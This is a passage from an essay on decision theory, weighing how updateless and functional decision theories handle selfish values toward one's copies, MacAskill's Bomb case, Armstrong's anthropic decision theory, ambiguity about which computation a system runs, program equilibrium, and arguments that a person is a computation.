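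The copy in the red room may have a reason to pay that doesn't depend on a theory of identity. If the copies feel like sisters, she should pay as long as a dollar for the other is worth more to her than fifty cents for herself. Adding the premise that the copies are different people defeats the selfish argument for paying but not the sisterly one, so the result of the substitution test depends on her values. UDT assumes fixed weights, and computational identity is one of several possible grounds for them.

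### Wei Dai's diagnosis

Dai has been raising this problem for years. The 2011 post considers three ways to design a selfish agent:

- Its utility could depend on its own perceptions. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning machine, works like this.
- It could have a fixed utility function over worlds that includes a detailed description of the agent, written when the agent was created.
- Its utility function could change as it learns. It starts by caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

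Agents that care about their own perceptions, and agents whose concern narrows as they learn, are not *reflectively consistent*, meaning they would replace their own way of deciding if they could. An agent with a built-in description of itself avoids this problem. But Dai says humans can't be such agents from the start, because we aren't born with detailed descriptions of ourselves.

A reader replied that a brain needs only a pointer. A file's address picks out the right data without describing it, as long as the address stays on the same computer. This is a plausible account of how people manage to be selfish, but it doesn't remove the conflict. If we copy a person along with her pointer, the pointer, like the word "me", picks out a different individual in each copy.

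Dai also asked what a selfish human should do about the inconsistency. A machine whose concern had narrowed would freeze its current values. A person could instead decide that the narrowing was a mistake and return to her earlier values. If she returned to the values she had before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish. Or she could keep an "irrational" decision theory because she values not having one that is too alien. Dai didn't choose between these options, and concluded that selfishness may raise as many hard philosophical problems as altruism.

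In 2023, Dai published a list of seven open problems for UDT and put this one first. Dai says UDT "solves" the problem by implicitly assuming that the agent has no indexical values. The assumption is built into the utility function's *type signature*, the kinds of input the function accepts. Dai has also said that the assumption wasn't wholly intentional, and that it is unclear how to remove it without losing the attractive features of updateless reasoning.

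Some simple algebra shows why it is hard to remove. Suppose we give an updateless agent a prior over positions as well as worlds, so that it maximises:

V(π) = Σ P(w) · [Σ P(i | w) · U(w, i, π)]

The outer sum runs over worlds and the inner one over the people the agent might be. For a given policy, the inner sum is a single number for each world, so we can write it as U′(w, π), without i. In the two rooms, it is half of the copies' total money. Maximising half of the total leads to the same choices as maximising all of it, so the selfish agent acts exactly like one who cares equally about both copies. To act selfishly, she has to use her knowledge that the room is red, and an updateless agent doesn't use such knowledge to re-evaluate her policy.

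### MacAskill's bomb

Many people have been convinced that FDT is wrong by a case called Bomb, from William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, which will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you and watched what the simulation did. If she predicted that you would take Right, she put a bomb in Left, and if she predicted Left, she put no bomb there. She made only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe and will never face a predictor again.

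FDT recommends Left. If you would take Left even on seeing the bomb, there is almost certainly no bomb and you save $100. This policy is better on average unless burning to death is at least as bad as losing about $10²⁶. CDT and EDT recommend Right. MacAskill argues that Left violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires you to choose the act with the highest payoff whenever you are certain of your situation and of what each act will bring. A reader of his draft compared this objection to that of a gambler who loses a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one and then complains that the bet doesn't look rational now.

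Dai suggested that indexical values may be part of what drives MacAskill's intuition. The problem description doesn't specify what the simulation sees. If it sees no bomb, it takes Left, which is free. A real bomb then means that the predictor has made a rare mistake, and UDT, like common sense, recommends Right. But if the simulation sees a bomb, a person who sees one can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she is selfish, she reasons that the simulation will end as soon as it chooses, so if she is the simulation, nothing she does matters to her. If she is real, Left will kill her, so she takes Right. UDT gives the wrong answer by her standards because it counts the $100 that the real person would save by taking Left, even if the one choosing is the simulation.

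Another participant replied that before opening her eyes, this person would want to commit to taking Left, because the commitment is worth about $50 to her if she has an even chance of being real. Dai accepted this but thought she could answer that she had made no such commitment. Dai had no reply to that unless somebody could show that indexical selfishness is mistaken. The participant then suggested that after seeing the bomb, the person could adopt UDT with a utility function that counts only people in her situation, and would then take Right. Dai pointed out that this would replace her selfishness with a different and possibly alien kind.

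Selfishness does affect the choice in this version. Suppose instead the simulated woman wants the real one to do well, as in Neal's argument for one-boxing. If she expects to take Left, she should think that the real woman almost never sees a bomb, so anyone who sees one is almost certainly the simulation and taking Left is sensible. If she expects to take Right, both women see a bomb and she has about an even chance of being the real one, so taking Left would be reckless. Even for a causal decision theorist, each choice makes sense to a woman who expects to make it. A purely selfish woman has no such reason to take Left.

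However, the dispute about Bomb remains if we remove the simulation. If the predictor worked from very accurate notes about how you reason, only one person's welfare would be at stake. If you were selfish, an ordinary U(w) could measure that welfare, so UDT could represent your values fully. UDT would still recommend Left, and most people still find this absurd.

Someone might reply that "this world" is also an indexical, and that you care only about the world you are actually in. A reader of *SUDT* proposed something similar for counterfactual mugging. The post had two outcomes, a good future and a disastrous one, and the reader divided each according to whether the person deciding lives in that world. An agent who is indifferent to worlds she doesn't inhabit will refuse the mugger. The post's author replied that an agent's values are part of the problem description, so a decision theory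 shouldn't constrain them, but doubted that this preference reproduces ordinary updating. The preference assigns the same constant value to every outcome in which nobody has your present experience. This makes no difference in counterfactual mugging, but it can change the answer in problems where your decision determines whether anyone has that experience.

Bomb is a problem of this kind. Let c be the constant, in dollars, and ignore the predictor's rare mistakes. If an agent's policy is to take Left, nobody sees the bomb, so the policy is worth c. If her policy is Right, she sees the bomb and loses $100. An updateless agent with these preferences takes Right only if c is below −$100, meaning she would rather pay $100 than have nobody in her position. MacAskill's reader takes Right whatever c is, because she treats the bomb in front of her as a fixed fact. Dai's diagnosis therefore explains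 the intuition when a simulation sees a bomb. In the version with notes, the disagreement is about whether to evaluate acts or policies.

### Armstrong's selfish and altruistic copies

In his *anthropic decision theory*, Stuart Armstrong makes an agent's attitude to her copies an explicit part of the problem. He presents the theory as a version of UDT for self-locating uncertainty, and his main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. In one variant, an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she creates two identical women, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, in identical rooms. If it lands heads, she creates only one of them, chosen at random. Every woman who exists can buy a coupon for £X that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. They think alike, so either all of them buy or none does.

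People usually ask what probability the women should assign to tails. Armstrong asks only what they should pay, and finds that this depends on whom they care about:

| Attitude | Expected value of buying | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist who adds up everyone's welfare | ½ × 2(1 − X) − ½X | £2/3 |
| Altruist who averages the copies' welfare | ½(1 − X) − ½X | £1/2 |
| Selfish, identifies with her body | ½(1 − X) − ¼X | £2/3 |
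| Selfish, identifies with her psychology | ½(1 − X) − ½X | £1/2 |

The two selfish women disagree only about what counts as "me". If Sleeping Beauty identifies with her body, she ignores the loss if the coin lands heads, because only Snow White exists in that world. If she identifies with her psychology, she cares about whoever exists after heads, because that woman has the same mind. On either view, she doesn't care about the other woman after tails. So a theory of personal identity can change what a selfish agent should pay for the coupon, even though all the women know the same facts about the coin and the coupon.

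Computational identity alone wouldn't determine the price. A woman who believed that both copies were her would still have to decide whether winning £1 in two rooms is twice as good for her as winning it in one. She should pay up to £2/3 if it is, but only up to £1/2 if she averages over her instances. Both ways of valuing the winnings fit the description "caring about all instances alike".

Armstrong goes further in footnotes, where he says that selfishness isn't a stable concept, because agents who could change their definition of it would have reason to do so. He also thinks we should infer a useful concept of identity from an agent's preferences, not the other way round. If he is right, nobody can argue that you should care about your copies *because* they are you, since calling them "you" would only report that you care about them. Computational identity would then be of no use in the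 two rooms. But Armstrong states this as his own view without arguing for it at length, and it conflicts with the common thought that we fear future pain because it will be ours.

Armstrong's theory also doesn't require the selfish woman in the red room to pay. One of its principles is that an agent can commit her future self to a decision, but he exempts future copies with different preferences, and notes that these include selfish copies. The theory also relies on *self-confirming linkings*, which are beliefs about how agents' decisions are related, such as "we will both choose alike", that come true if all the agents accept them. Such a belief can help two prisoners who each have a choice to make, but the woman in the blue room has no choice to link with. Armstrong describes the theory as a practical way to secure certain gains, and explicitly not as the ideal theory of rational choice.

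### Dividing utility into two parts

Dai also suggests splitting the utility function into an updateless part concerned with other people and a part concerned with yourself that changes as you make observations. Dai illustrates the motive with a counterfactual mugging for much smaller stakes, in which you are asked to pay $100 on tails and would have received $101 on heads. A fully updateless agent pays, but someone who cares even slightly less about the person in the other world refuses, because she pays only if a dollar there is worth more to her than about 99 cents here.

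This is a more realistic picture of human motives than either pure selfishness or equal concern. To see how much it helps in the two rooms, suppose that each copy values a dollar for the other at λ dollars for herself, where λ is between 0 and 1. With her eyes shut, she values the policy of paying at:

½(−1 + 2λ) + ½(2 − λ) = ½(1 + λ)

After seeing red, she values the policy at −1 + 2λ. If λ is 0.3, it is worth $0.65 to her before she looks and −$0.40 afterwards. The conflict disappears only if λ is at least one half.

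More generally, suppose that paying $1 gives the other copy b dollars. With her eyes shut, the woman wants to pay whenever b is more than 1. Once she has seen red, she wants to pay only when b is more than 1/λ. If λ is 0.3, she changes her mind whenever b is between 1 and about 3.33. This range narrows as she cares more about the other copy, but it disappears only if she cares about both copies equally. Splitting the function therefore describes a partly selfish person accurately, but it doesn't make her consistent.

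### Do selfish values survive reflection?

Some defenders of updateless theories say that the selfish person is at fault for the inconsistency. One participant in the discussion of Dai's 2023 list argued that it always makes sense to commit yourself in advance to caring about your copies, so failing to do so is irrational. The participant compared it to hyperbolic discounting, in which someone prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but takes the $100 on day 30. In both cases, versions of one agent disagree about what is valuable, and a rational agent should be able to settle the disagreement by a kind of internal negotiation.

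The selfish woman can lose money this way. Before the copies open their eyes, a trader could charge each of them $0.40 for a contract that binds her to pay if her room is red. The one who sees red would then pay him $0.90 to cancel it. The trader ends up with $1.70, and nobody receives the $2.

But a trader can exploit a group of people with conflicting interests in much the same way, and this doesn't show that each of them ought to want what is best for the group. The argument for commitment also depends on when the woman can change her values. With her eyes shut, she would choose to become someone who cares about both copies. If she can't change her values until she has seen red, she will choose to care only about the woman in the red room, permanently. Either change would make her consistent, but after the first she pays and after the second she refuses. To prefer the earlier change, we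 need a reason to give her earlier position authority over her later one, just as in the story of Alice, Bob and Clare.

An agent able to change itself might not give up selfishness, even if it had the chance early on. In the discussion of *SUDT*, Dai gave several reasons an AI might stay selfish, including that selfish copies might find another way to cooperate despite their conflicting preferences, or that the AI might simply value being selfish. A critic asked how an agent about to be copied could coherently want each copy to care only about itself, since it should want both copies to pursue whatever it now wants to happen in the world. The critic concluded that such an agent would have to care more about how its copies decide than about everything else at stake. This preference would be unusual, but parents who want their children to lead their own lives have something like it.

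A reader of Dai's 2011 post wondered whether people really have selfish values or just assume, without noticing, that other people's experiences aren't as real as their own. If they do assume this, a person who corrected the mistake would become less selfish, and the objection to UDT would be much weaker. The reader doubted that neuroscience alone could decide between these descriptions, because choosing which of a person's habits to call her "true values" already involves a moral judgement. But nobody in these discussions has shown that the woman in the red room mistakenly thinks the experiences of her copy in the blue room are less real, and she can believe that the copy's pleasure is as real as hers and still prefer her own.

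Inconsistency also doesn't single out selfish values. Another participant observed that agents without indexical values are inconsistent too if they update on what they see. A perfect altruist who updates wants to pay in counterfactual mugging before she sees the coin, but refuses after seeing tails. In the two rooms, though, she pays both before and after she looks. Selfishness and updating are therefore separate sources of conflict, and giving up only one doesn't guarantee consistency.

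### Leaving selfishness out of machines

Dai has suggested that indexical values may be irrelevant or undesirable when designing AI. Giving an AI a utility function over centred worlds doesn't seem to make sense, so UDT's inability to accommodate one is not a defect in a theory of how AIs should ideally decide. A designer who wants a machine to serve a particular person can still refer to that person by description, much as an outsider can wish Ann well without using the word "me". Copying the machine would then create no conflict, because every copy would be trying to help the same person.

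This is a reasonable answer for someone choosing what to build, although a designer might still produce a machine with selfish values by accident. It doesn't help a person who already has such values and wants to know whether to pay. Dai makes the same distinction and says that the incompatibility would be a problem for a decision theory meant for humans.

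## When two systems run the same computation

The two-rooms case stipulated that the two women were exact copies. Real agents and predictors may not be, so we need to know when two of them run the same computation. The shared-output claim and computational identity both depend on the answer. If there is no fact about which function a brain computes, it makes no sense to say that deciding settles that function's output everywhere, or that you exist wherever it runs.

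### One device, two functions

Suppose an electronic component has two input wires and one output wire, each carrying a high or low voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, and low otherwise. An engineer who reads high as 1 will say the component computes AND, since it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. One who reads low as 1 will say it computes OR, since it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1.

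| Voltages in | Voltage out | High read as 1 (AND) | Low read as 1 (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The engineers agree about every voltage, and nothing inside the component shows that one of them has read it correctly.

Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, which is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Suppose the automaton alternates between two states, A and B, for seven minutes. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can label its states in the odd minutes "A" and its states in the even minutes "B". The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the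 automaton does. John Searle similarly claimed in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He concluded that observers assign computation to an object and that it isn't part of the object's physics. If he and Putnam are right, the view that a person is a computation has the absurd consequence that you exist in every large wall.

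David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's labelling covers only what the rock actually did, whereas a program also determines what would have happened from other states and with other inputs. For example, a calculator that shows 7336 for one sum would have shown a different number for a different sum. Chalmers found that matching the program in these other cases isn't enough, because a rock containing a clock and a dial could do that for simple automata that take no input. He therefore also required the parts of a complex computational state to correspond to separate parts of the object, and those parts to affect each other as the program specifies. Unlike a wall, a brain might meet this requirement for an enormous number of possible states.

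This is a convincing answer to the rock and wall examples. But the electronic component passes Chalmers's test as both an AND gate and an OR gate, because it would give the correct output for every input on either reading. Chalmers accepts that one object can run several computations, and denies only that every object runs all of them.

### The objection to functional decision theory

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill uses the remaining ambiguity to argue against FDT. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours, except that it displays a minus sign whenever ours wouldn't and omits it whenever ours would. If the sign means "negative" in that country, the foreign calculator computes the answer and then negates it, so it runs a different algorithm from ours. If the sign means "positive" there, it runs the same algorithm and only the notation differs. MacAskill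 thinks there is no deeper fact about which interpretation is correct. He concludes that there is also no fact about whether a predictor's simulation runs your algorithm, so FDT recommends taking one box under one interpretation of the simulation and two boxes under another.

He also considers the possibility that too many things run your algorithm. Part of the US economy might happen to have the same structure as FDT's algorithm. An agent who supposes that the algorithm gives a different output would then have to suppose that the economy is different too, and consider the effects when deciding about the boxes.

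Wolfgang Schwarz raises a related problem in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He takes FDT to require an agent to suppose that FDT *in general* recommends an act, in which case everyone who follows FDT in that situation performs it. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man probably wouldn't exist. He would rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT recommends that he have children.

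The father and son share only a decision rule and, supposedly, a problem; the father isn't a copy or simulation of his son. But the father chose decades earlier, with a different income and a different partner. If these details make it a different problem, the son's choice has no bearing on whether he was born. Schwarz also asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a new answer to one problem may assume that its answers to other problems stay the same. If she may not, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem. So even if we knew which program two people ran, we would still have to decide what counts as giving it the same input.

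### What relabelling leaves unchanged

One reader answered MacAskill that his two calculators are plainly isomorphic, which means that reversing the sign converts one's behaviour into the other's. In the same way, a simulation that prints its choices in French is isomorphic to the agent it simulates. If it prints "deux boîtes" ("two boxes"), the predictor leaves box B empty, and the agent does not get the million, whatever we say the simulation computes. A predictor who has been right 99 times out of 100 has that record however we label the computation. It is also a physical fact that she would have made a different forecast if she had examined a different sort of person.

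Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2009. Suppose you type 3 + 3 into a calculator and it displays 6. You could treat this as a fact about addition, a fact about this kind of circuit, or evidence that 3 + 3 is even. You may learn different things from each, but if your reasoning is sound, they will never lead you to contradictory conclusions about another calculator. You therefore don't have to choose one as the computation the device *really* runs.

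MacAskill anticipated part of this reply. He thinks the same indeterminacy affects any account of when one process depends on another, even one that doesn't require them to run the same algorithm. His example doesn't support this broader claim, because if the ordinary calculator had shown 5, the foreign one would have shown −5, whatever the minus sign means. FDT needs that sort of link between the agent and the predictor, and doesn't need to call their algorithms "the same".

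The economy case depends on how we match the economy to the algorithm. Suppose we label today's wheat price "one box" only because the agent has in fact taken one box. If she had taken both, we would have given the same price the other label, so supposing that she takes both tells us nothing about the price. The rule for the foreign calculator is different because we can state it before anyone types a sum. If we could also state a rule for the wheat price in advance, and it held however the agent reasoned, the connection would be astonishing, but it would no longer be obvious that she should ignore it. Abram Demski, a decision theorist who commented on MacAskill's draft, was more worried about accidental matches with the economy. He agreed that a satisfactory account of computation should exclude them, and called this one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

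FDT ignores some reliable correlations, such as the one between smoking and the lesion, so the predictor's track record isn't enough for it. Its defenders therefore have to explain which physical facts make a correlation count. If the predictor examined you, they can appeal to causes, because she would have made a different forecast if you had been disposed to choose differently at the time, whereas a different disposition wouldn't have removed the lesion. This explanation doesn't work for twins at opposite ends of the universe, because neither has ever had any effect on the other or on anyone who examined both.

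If the distant twins are exact physical duplicates in identical surroundings, deterministic laws guarantee that they will act alike. If they are built differently, something else has to connect their actions. A defender of FDT gave the example of twins written in two programming languages that are identical except that capital and small letters are swapped. One twin can prove that translating a program between these languages never changes its behaviour. If she supposes that her own program cooperates, she can deduce that her twin's does too. The proof works whether or not we call the two programs the same algorithm.

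Ambiguity about which computation a machine is running is a more serious problem for computational identity than for the shared-output claim. Advice can refer to an arbitrary description of a machine as long as every sound description leads to the same advice. But whether *you* exist inside the machine shouldn't depend on how an engineer chooses to read its voltages. A believer in computational identity could say that you exist wherever, under some legitimate reading, the machine runs your computation, but she would then need a complete account of which readings are legitimate.

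Demski defends the search for such an account by arguing that we need one anyway. If, as he thinks, whether an organism is suffering depends on which computation is running, the study of consciousness faces the same difficulty. This is true for people who accept computationalism about mind, but an animalist who thinks that consciousness is biological has no such need, and she takes on the difficulty only if she adopts FDT. Demski also suggests that the links between functions could be subjective, like a person's prior probabilities, although he admits that adding more indeterminacy to a theory still makes it worse.

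### How similar is similar enough?

Most pairs of reasoners are neither exact copies nor related by a neat translation. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* asks whether changing your algorithm would also change that of your brother or a near-exact copy of you. A measure of similarity shouldn't depend on irrelevant details, such as whether you make the same jokes. It also can't just be the correlation between your choices, as we saw with the smoking lesion.

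The essay gives a counterexample to counting only correlations between algorithms. This rule would exclude a lesion, since a lesion isn't an algorithm. In the counterexample, an algorithm checks whether you have a harmless lesion. If you do, the algorithm damages your health and makes you more likely to smoke. Your choice to smoke is then correlated with the algorithm's output, so under the rule you shouldn't smoke, even though smoking still does no harm.

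Even if we could measure dependence, the amount that cooperation requires would vary with the payoffs, so there is no single degree of similarity at which one person's choice starts to matter to another's. Let s be the increase in the probability that your twin cooperates when you change your own output from "defect" to "cooperate". With the payoffs used earlier, s has to be above 0.001, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. But suppose that you each get $3 if you both cooperate and $1 if you both defect, and that a lone defector gets $4 and the other player nothing. Cooperating then gains you s × $3 and costs you $1, so s has to be more than a third.

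Treating dependence as a matter of degree also helps with another of MacAskill's objections. He imagines a physical process that merely correlates with your choice gradually becoming more complicated until it counts as a predictor. At some point a tiny change in its structure will switch FDT's recommendation from two boxes to one, which he finds implausible. His critics replied that every theory that picks the best option has such switching points. If two hotels are equally good and one slowly raises its price, at some point you will prefer the other. This is a good reply if dependence grows smoothly, because the two options are then almost equally good when the recommendation changes. But if running the same algorithm is all-or-nothing, a trivial difference can change the value of one-boxing by hundreds of thousands of dollars, and MacAskill is right to object.

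Demski applies the idea of partial dependence to a predictor who looks only at nationality and knows that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Suppose you are a Scot who takes both boxes, partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. When you imagine reasoning differently, you might imagine those readers reasoning differently too. That would slightly change how often Scots take one box, but perhaps not enough to change the predictor's forecast. A defender of FDT may need to treat the case this way, but nobody has a method for working out whether the right figure is 10%, 2% or 50%.

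*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* also presents near-copies as a paradox. In its example, someone who has been psychologically identical to you until now defects against you in a prisoner's dilemma. If you defect too, the two of you have run the same algorithm, so you should have cooperated. If you cooperate, you have run different algorithms, so you should have defected. This reasoning assumes that your choice determines whether the algorithms are the same. But if you are both deterministic and have identical inputs, you can't act differently, and supposing that you cooperate means supposing that the other person does too. If you *can* act differently, there was already some difference between you, or chance was involved, and your shared past didn't make you instances of one function. The paradox therefore fails, though the case shows that a history of agreement is poor evidence of dependence.

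### What program are you?

Levinstein and Soares write that functional decision theorists think of agents as instantiations of a decision algorithm, combined with beliefs and utilities. An instantiation is physical, so this doesn't make a person an abstract object, but it does require a boundary between the algorithm and the beliefs supplied to it. The economist Robin Hanson asked about this boundary in a 2009 LessWrong post, *What Program Are You?* If the laws of physics are your program and everything else is data, then every object in the universe runs your program, and you should choose as if you controlled all of them. You control only yourself if each exact physical state is a separate program.

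Hanson said that if identity is central to a theory of how agents *ought* to act, the theory also needs an account of how they ought to identify themselves. This is an early form of the objection that the theories depend on a doctrine of identity. Dai replied that causal decision theory has the same problem, since you could regard yourself as both players in a prisoner's dilemma and choose among all four combinations of moves, though nobody does. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a causal decision theorist can identify her options by finding out which movements her decision causes. Dai also suggested that we have to supply the theory with the division between program and data, as we supply it with utilities. Hanson answered that the right division rarely seemed obvious to him.

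Yudkowsky, who was then developing a predecessor of FDT, said that "this computation" in his theory refers to the formula that selects the act with the highest expected utility, not to a whole brain. Anything else whose behaviour follows from the formula's output is linked to the agent, so she doesn't have to work out which beings count as her. If so, the question of which program she *is* doesn't arise. But Yudkowsky acknowledged that he didn't know how the theory should treat an agent who only approximates the formula. This is a large gap, since people approximate it at best.

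A commenter on Soares's notes to Carlsmith proposed drawing the boundary by what the parties know of each other. Two sisters, for example, might each have to choose whether to cooperate. They differ in temperament, politics and skill at arithmetic, but each knows that the other understands a certain argument for cooperating, and each knows that the other knows this. The commenter suggests treating this common knowledge as a small decision procedure, an "adjudicator", which belongs to neither sister. Each can let it influence what she does. Two people can have some common knowledge much more easily than they can have matching minds, and the proposal doesn't treat them as one person.

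The sisters still need a reason to obey the adjudicator. A causal decision theorist could understand it perfectly, know that her sister will obey it, and still defect. The proposal also works less well for Newcomb's problem, where the predictor may know a lot about you while you know nothing about how she works.

### An agent that knows its own program

Dai thought that decision theory could be well defined only if it treated agents as algorithms. An AI that knows its own source code S can take the consequences of doing X to be whatever follows logically from the statement "S outputs X". Dai didn't see how to define consequences as exactly for an agent regarded as a physical object, because not even a superintelligence could know every detail of its own physical state.

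The definition has trouble with impossible outputs, because anything follows from a false statement. A standard example is an AI that must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. It looks for proofs of the form "if S outputs X, I get so many dollars" and takes the option with the best proven result. If it finds a proof that "if S outputs 'ten', I get nothing", it takes the $5. That makes "S outputs 'ten'" false, so the absurd conditional is true and the AI never discovers a mistake. One remedy is the "chicken rule", which has the AI immediately perform any act it proves it won't perform. As long as its proofs are sound, it can never prove in advance that it will reject an option, so it can't reach the absurd conditional in this way. Demski cites decision theories based on provability as evidence that FDT's reasoning about impossible outputs can be made precise, at least in simple formal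 models.

Humans don't know their own source code, if they have any. Dai included this in the 2023 list of open problems for UDT, and said it raises some suspicion that the algorithmic view is the wrong approach, although the physical view doesn't seem to help either. This matters for the whole dispute because the best argument for thinking in terms of algorithms applies to agents that do know their source code.

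DiGiovanni thinks the physical view is good enough, because people can reason about their decisions even if "decision" is a vague concept and they don't know every detail of themselves. His version of EDT asks what to expect if your brain goes through the process of deciding, given everything else you know, including your reasoning so far. Suppose you think your sister is 70% likely to cooperate if you do and 60% likely if you don't. The difference is 0.1, so you should cooperate when $1,000,000 is at stake and defect in the game for $3. This doesn't require the two of you to run the same program, or anyone to specify what your program is.

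DiGiovanni's theory handles near-copies better than FDT does, because it replaces an unexplained measure of dependence with ordinary probabilities. These may be hard to estimate, but we already estimate how likely our relatives are to agree with us. But the theory also inherits the difficulties of EDT. It recommends paying the sender of the letter about termites, and unless he adds a rule about policies, it doesn't recommend paying Omega after the coin has landed tails.

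### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considers games where each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. In the prisoner's dilemma, you could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it, character for character, and defects otherwise. If you and your opponent both submit this program, both programs cooperate and you each receive $1,000,000. If you submit anything else, your opponent's program defects and you receive at most $1,000. The same is true for your opponent, so neither of you can gain by changing your submission.

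You can reach this conclusion using CDT, because the text you submit causes the other program to cooperate. You also don't have to care about your opponent or think of the two programs as one agent. But checking for identical text is fragile, since a single extra space in one program leads to mutual defection.

LaVictoire, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2014) removed this weakness in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. Their program FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even though each one's choice depends on the other's, and even if different people wrote them in different ways. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

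1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If P is provable, each FairBot can prove that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate and P is true.
3. The formal system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves P. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

The same paper describes PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot but defects against a program that always cooperates. PrudentBot chooses based on what it can prove about its opponent, so its cooperation doesn't depend on counting the opponent as itself.

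These results show that separate agents with different programs can cooperate because of logical facts about each other. They also give a precise meaning to "your output depends on mine" for such agents. The choice of labels doesn't matter here, because the rules of the game specify which physical output counts as cooperating. But the results concern which program to submit, and that choice comes before the game and affects the other player causally. Two people who are already in separate rooms and can't read each other's minds haven't submitted programs, so a causal decision theorist in that position can accept every theorem about FairBot and still defect.

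## Whether a person is a computation

Even if there were always a fact about which computation a brain runs, it wouldn't follow that anything running your computation is *you*. That claim needs a separate argument, and most arguments for it start out as arguments about consciousness.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Imagine that surgeons replace one of your neurons with a tiny device that responds to every signal just as the neuron would have. You stay awake and notice no change. Some years later they replace another, and they continue until you have no neurons left. A reader raised this old thought experiment in the discussion of Rob Bensinger's *When is a mind me?* (2024), the post that prompted LessWrong's exchange about computationalism that year. The argument goes like this:

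1. Replacing one neuron with a device that sends the same signals leaves the rest of the brain working as before.
2. One such replacement never makes a conscious mind unconscious.
3. So a brain made entirely of devices still has a conscious mind.
4. I survive each replacement.
5. So the person with the artificial brain is me.
6. Only the computation lasted throughout, so whatever runs it is me.

The first three lines are about minds. Line 4 introduces a new assumption about identity, and line 6 adds a much stronger claim. The rest of the body lasted too, and each stage of the brain grew out of the one before, so the computation isn't the only thing that lasted. If you replace every plank of a ship over thirty years, you may still have the same ship, but if a shipyard builds another from the same plans, that is a second ship. So someone who accepts everything up to line 5 has no reason yet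 to think that a simulation in a predictor's laboratory is her.

The claims about consciousness are also open to doubt. The reader suggested spacing the operations years apart, so that friends and family would have years to check whether the patient was still the same. But the devices are designed to preserve behaviour, so the family would be satisfied even if the patient had lost consciousness years earlier.

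Another reader described a worry that he thought came from Wei Dai. A computer simulating you might find a smaller network with the same inputs and outputs as a group of simulated neurons, and substitute it to save time. If we allow every substitution that preserves behaviour, we could end up with a program that claims to be conscious and isn't. A defender can reply that replacing neurons one at a time keeps the brain's structure, whereas these shortcuts remove it. That distinction is reasonable, but it means that matching inputs and outputs isn't enough, and we need a theory of consciousness to decide how much structure to keep.

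### Fevers, octopuses and wristwatches

Line 1 of that argument assumes that nothing inside a neuron matters except the signals it sends. One contributor to the LessWrong discussions defended this by pointing out how much disturbance a conscious brain can tolerate:

1. If consciousness depended on fine details inside neurons, small changes to those details would end it.
2. Alcohol, caffeine and fever change them throughout the brain, and people stay conscious.
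3. So consciousness depends on the brain's larger pattern of activity.
4. So any system with the right pattern would be conscious.
5. So any system with *my* pattern would be me.

The contributor, who argued only for the claims about consciousness, added that octopuses and birds seem to be conscious although their brains are built very differently from ours. This is good evidence that consciousness doesn't depend on the exact state of each neuron. But a process can need something and still tolerate variation in it. A fire, for example, needs oxygen but can burn at many different levels of it. Another participant said that biology is full of accidents that evolution never removed, and saw no reason why the brain's way of producing consciousness should be an exception.

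The argument moves from mind to identity at line 5. This is a large step, because an octopus could be conscious for the same reason as you without being you. You also remain the same *person* through a fever, but you remain the same organism too, so we can't tell from fevers whether the pattern or the organism makes you the same person.

A different argument starts from the things we say about ourselves. If you truthfully report seeing your wristwatch, the watch is among the causes of your words. The contributor who made this comparison applied it to consciousness and the sense of identity:

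1. When I truthfully report something about myself, what I report is among the causes of my words.
2. I would say the same thing if my brain were slightly colder or I were hanging upside down, so the exact arrangement of its atoms doesn't explain my report.
3. My brain's inputs, outputs and algorithms do explain it.
4. So my consciousness and my sense of identity are features of my brain's algorithms.

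The contributor conceded that this falls short of computationalism. He said that consciousness and identity might be confused ideas that correspond to nothing. Alternatively, we might perceive them through some input channel, as we perceive a watch, though he couldn't think of a plausible theory of that kind. A critic objected that nobody has identified a brain algorithm and that the brain may be special-purpose hardware with no separate software. But a pocket calculator is special-purpose hardware and still computes, which weakens the objection.

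The more serious gap is between a *sense* of identity and identity itself. Suppose that you and an exact copy of you both say, "I grew up in Leeds." An animalist thinks that your statement is true and the copy's is false, while a believer in computational identity thinks that both are true. The same algorithm explains why each of you said it equally well on either view.

### Bensinger's teleporter

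Bensinger argues about identity more directly. He imagines a teleporter that destroys your body and builds an exact atomic copy in a room on a space station. The room looks just like the one you left, so until you open the door you can't tell whether the machine has worked. He then extends the argument to uploading, which means replacing a brain with a computer emulation of it:

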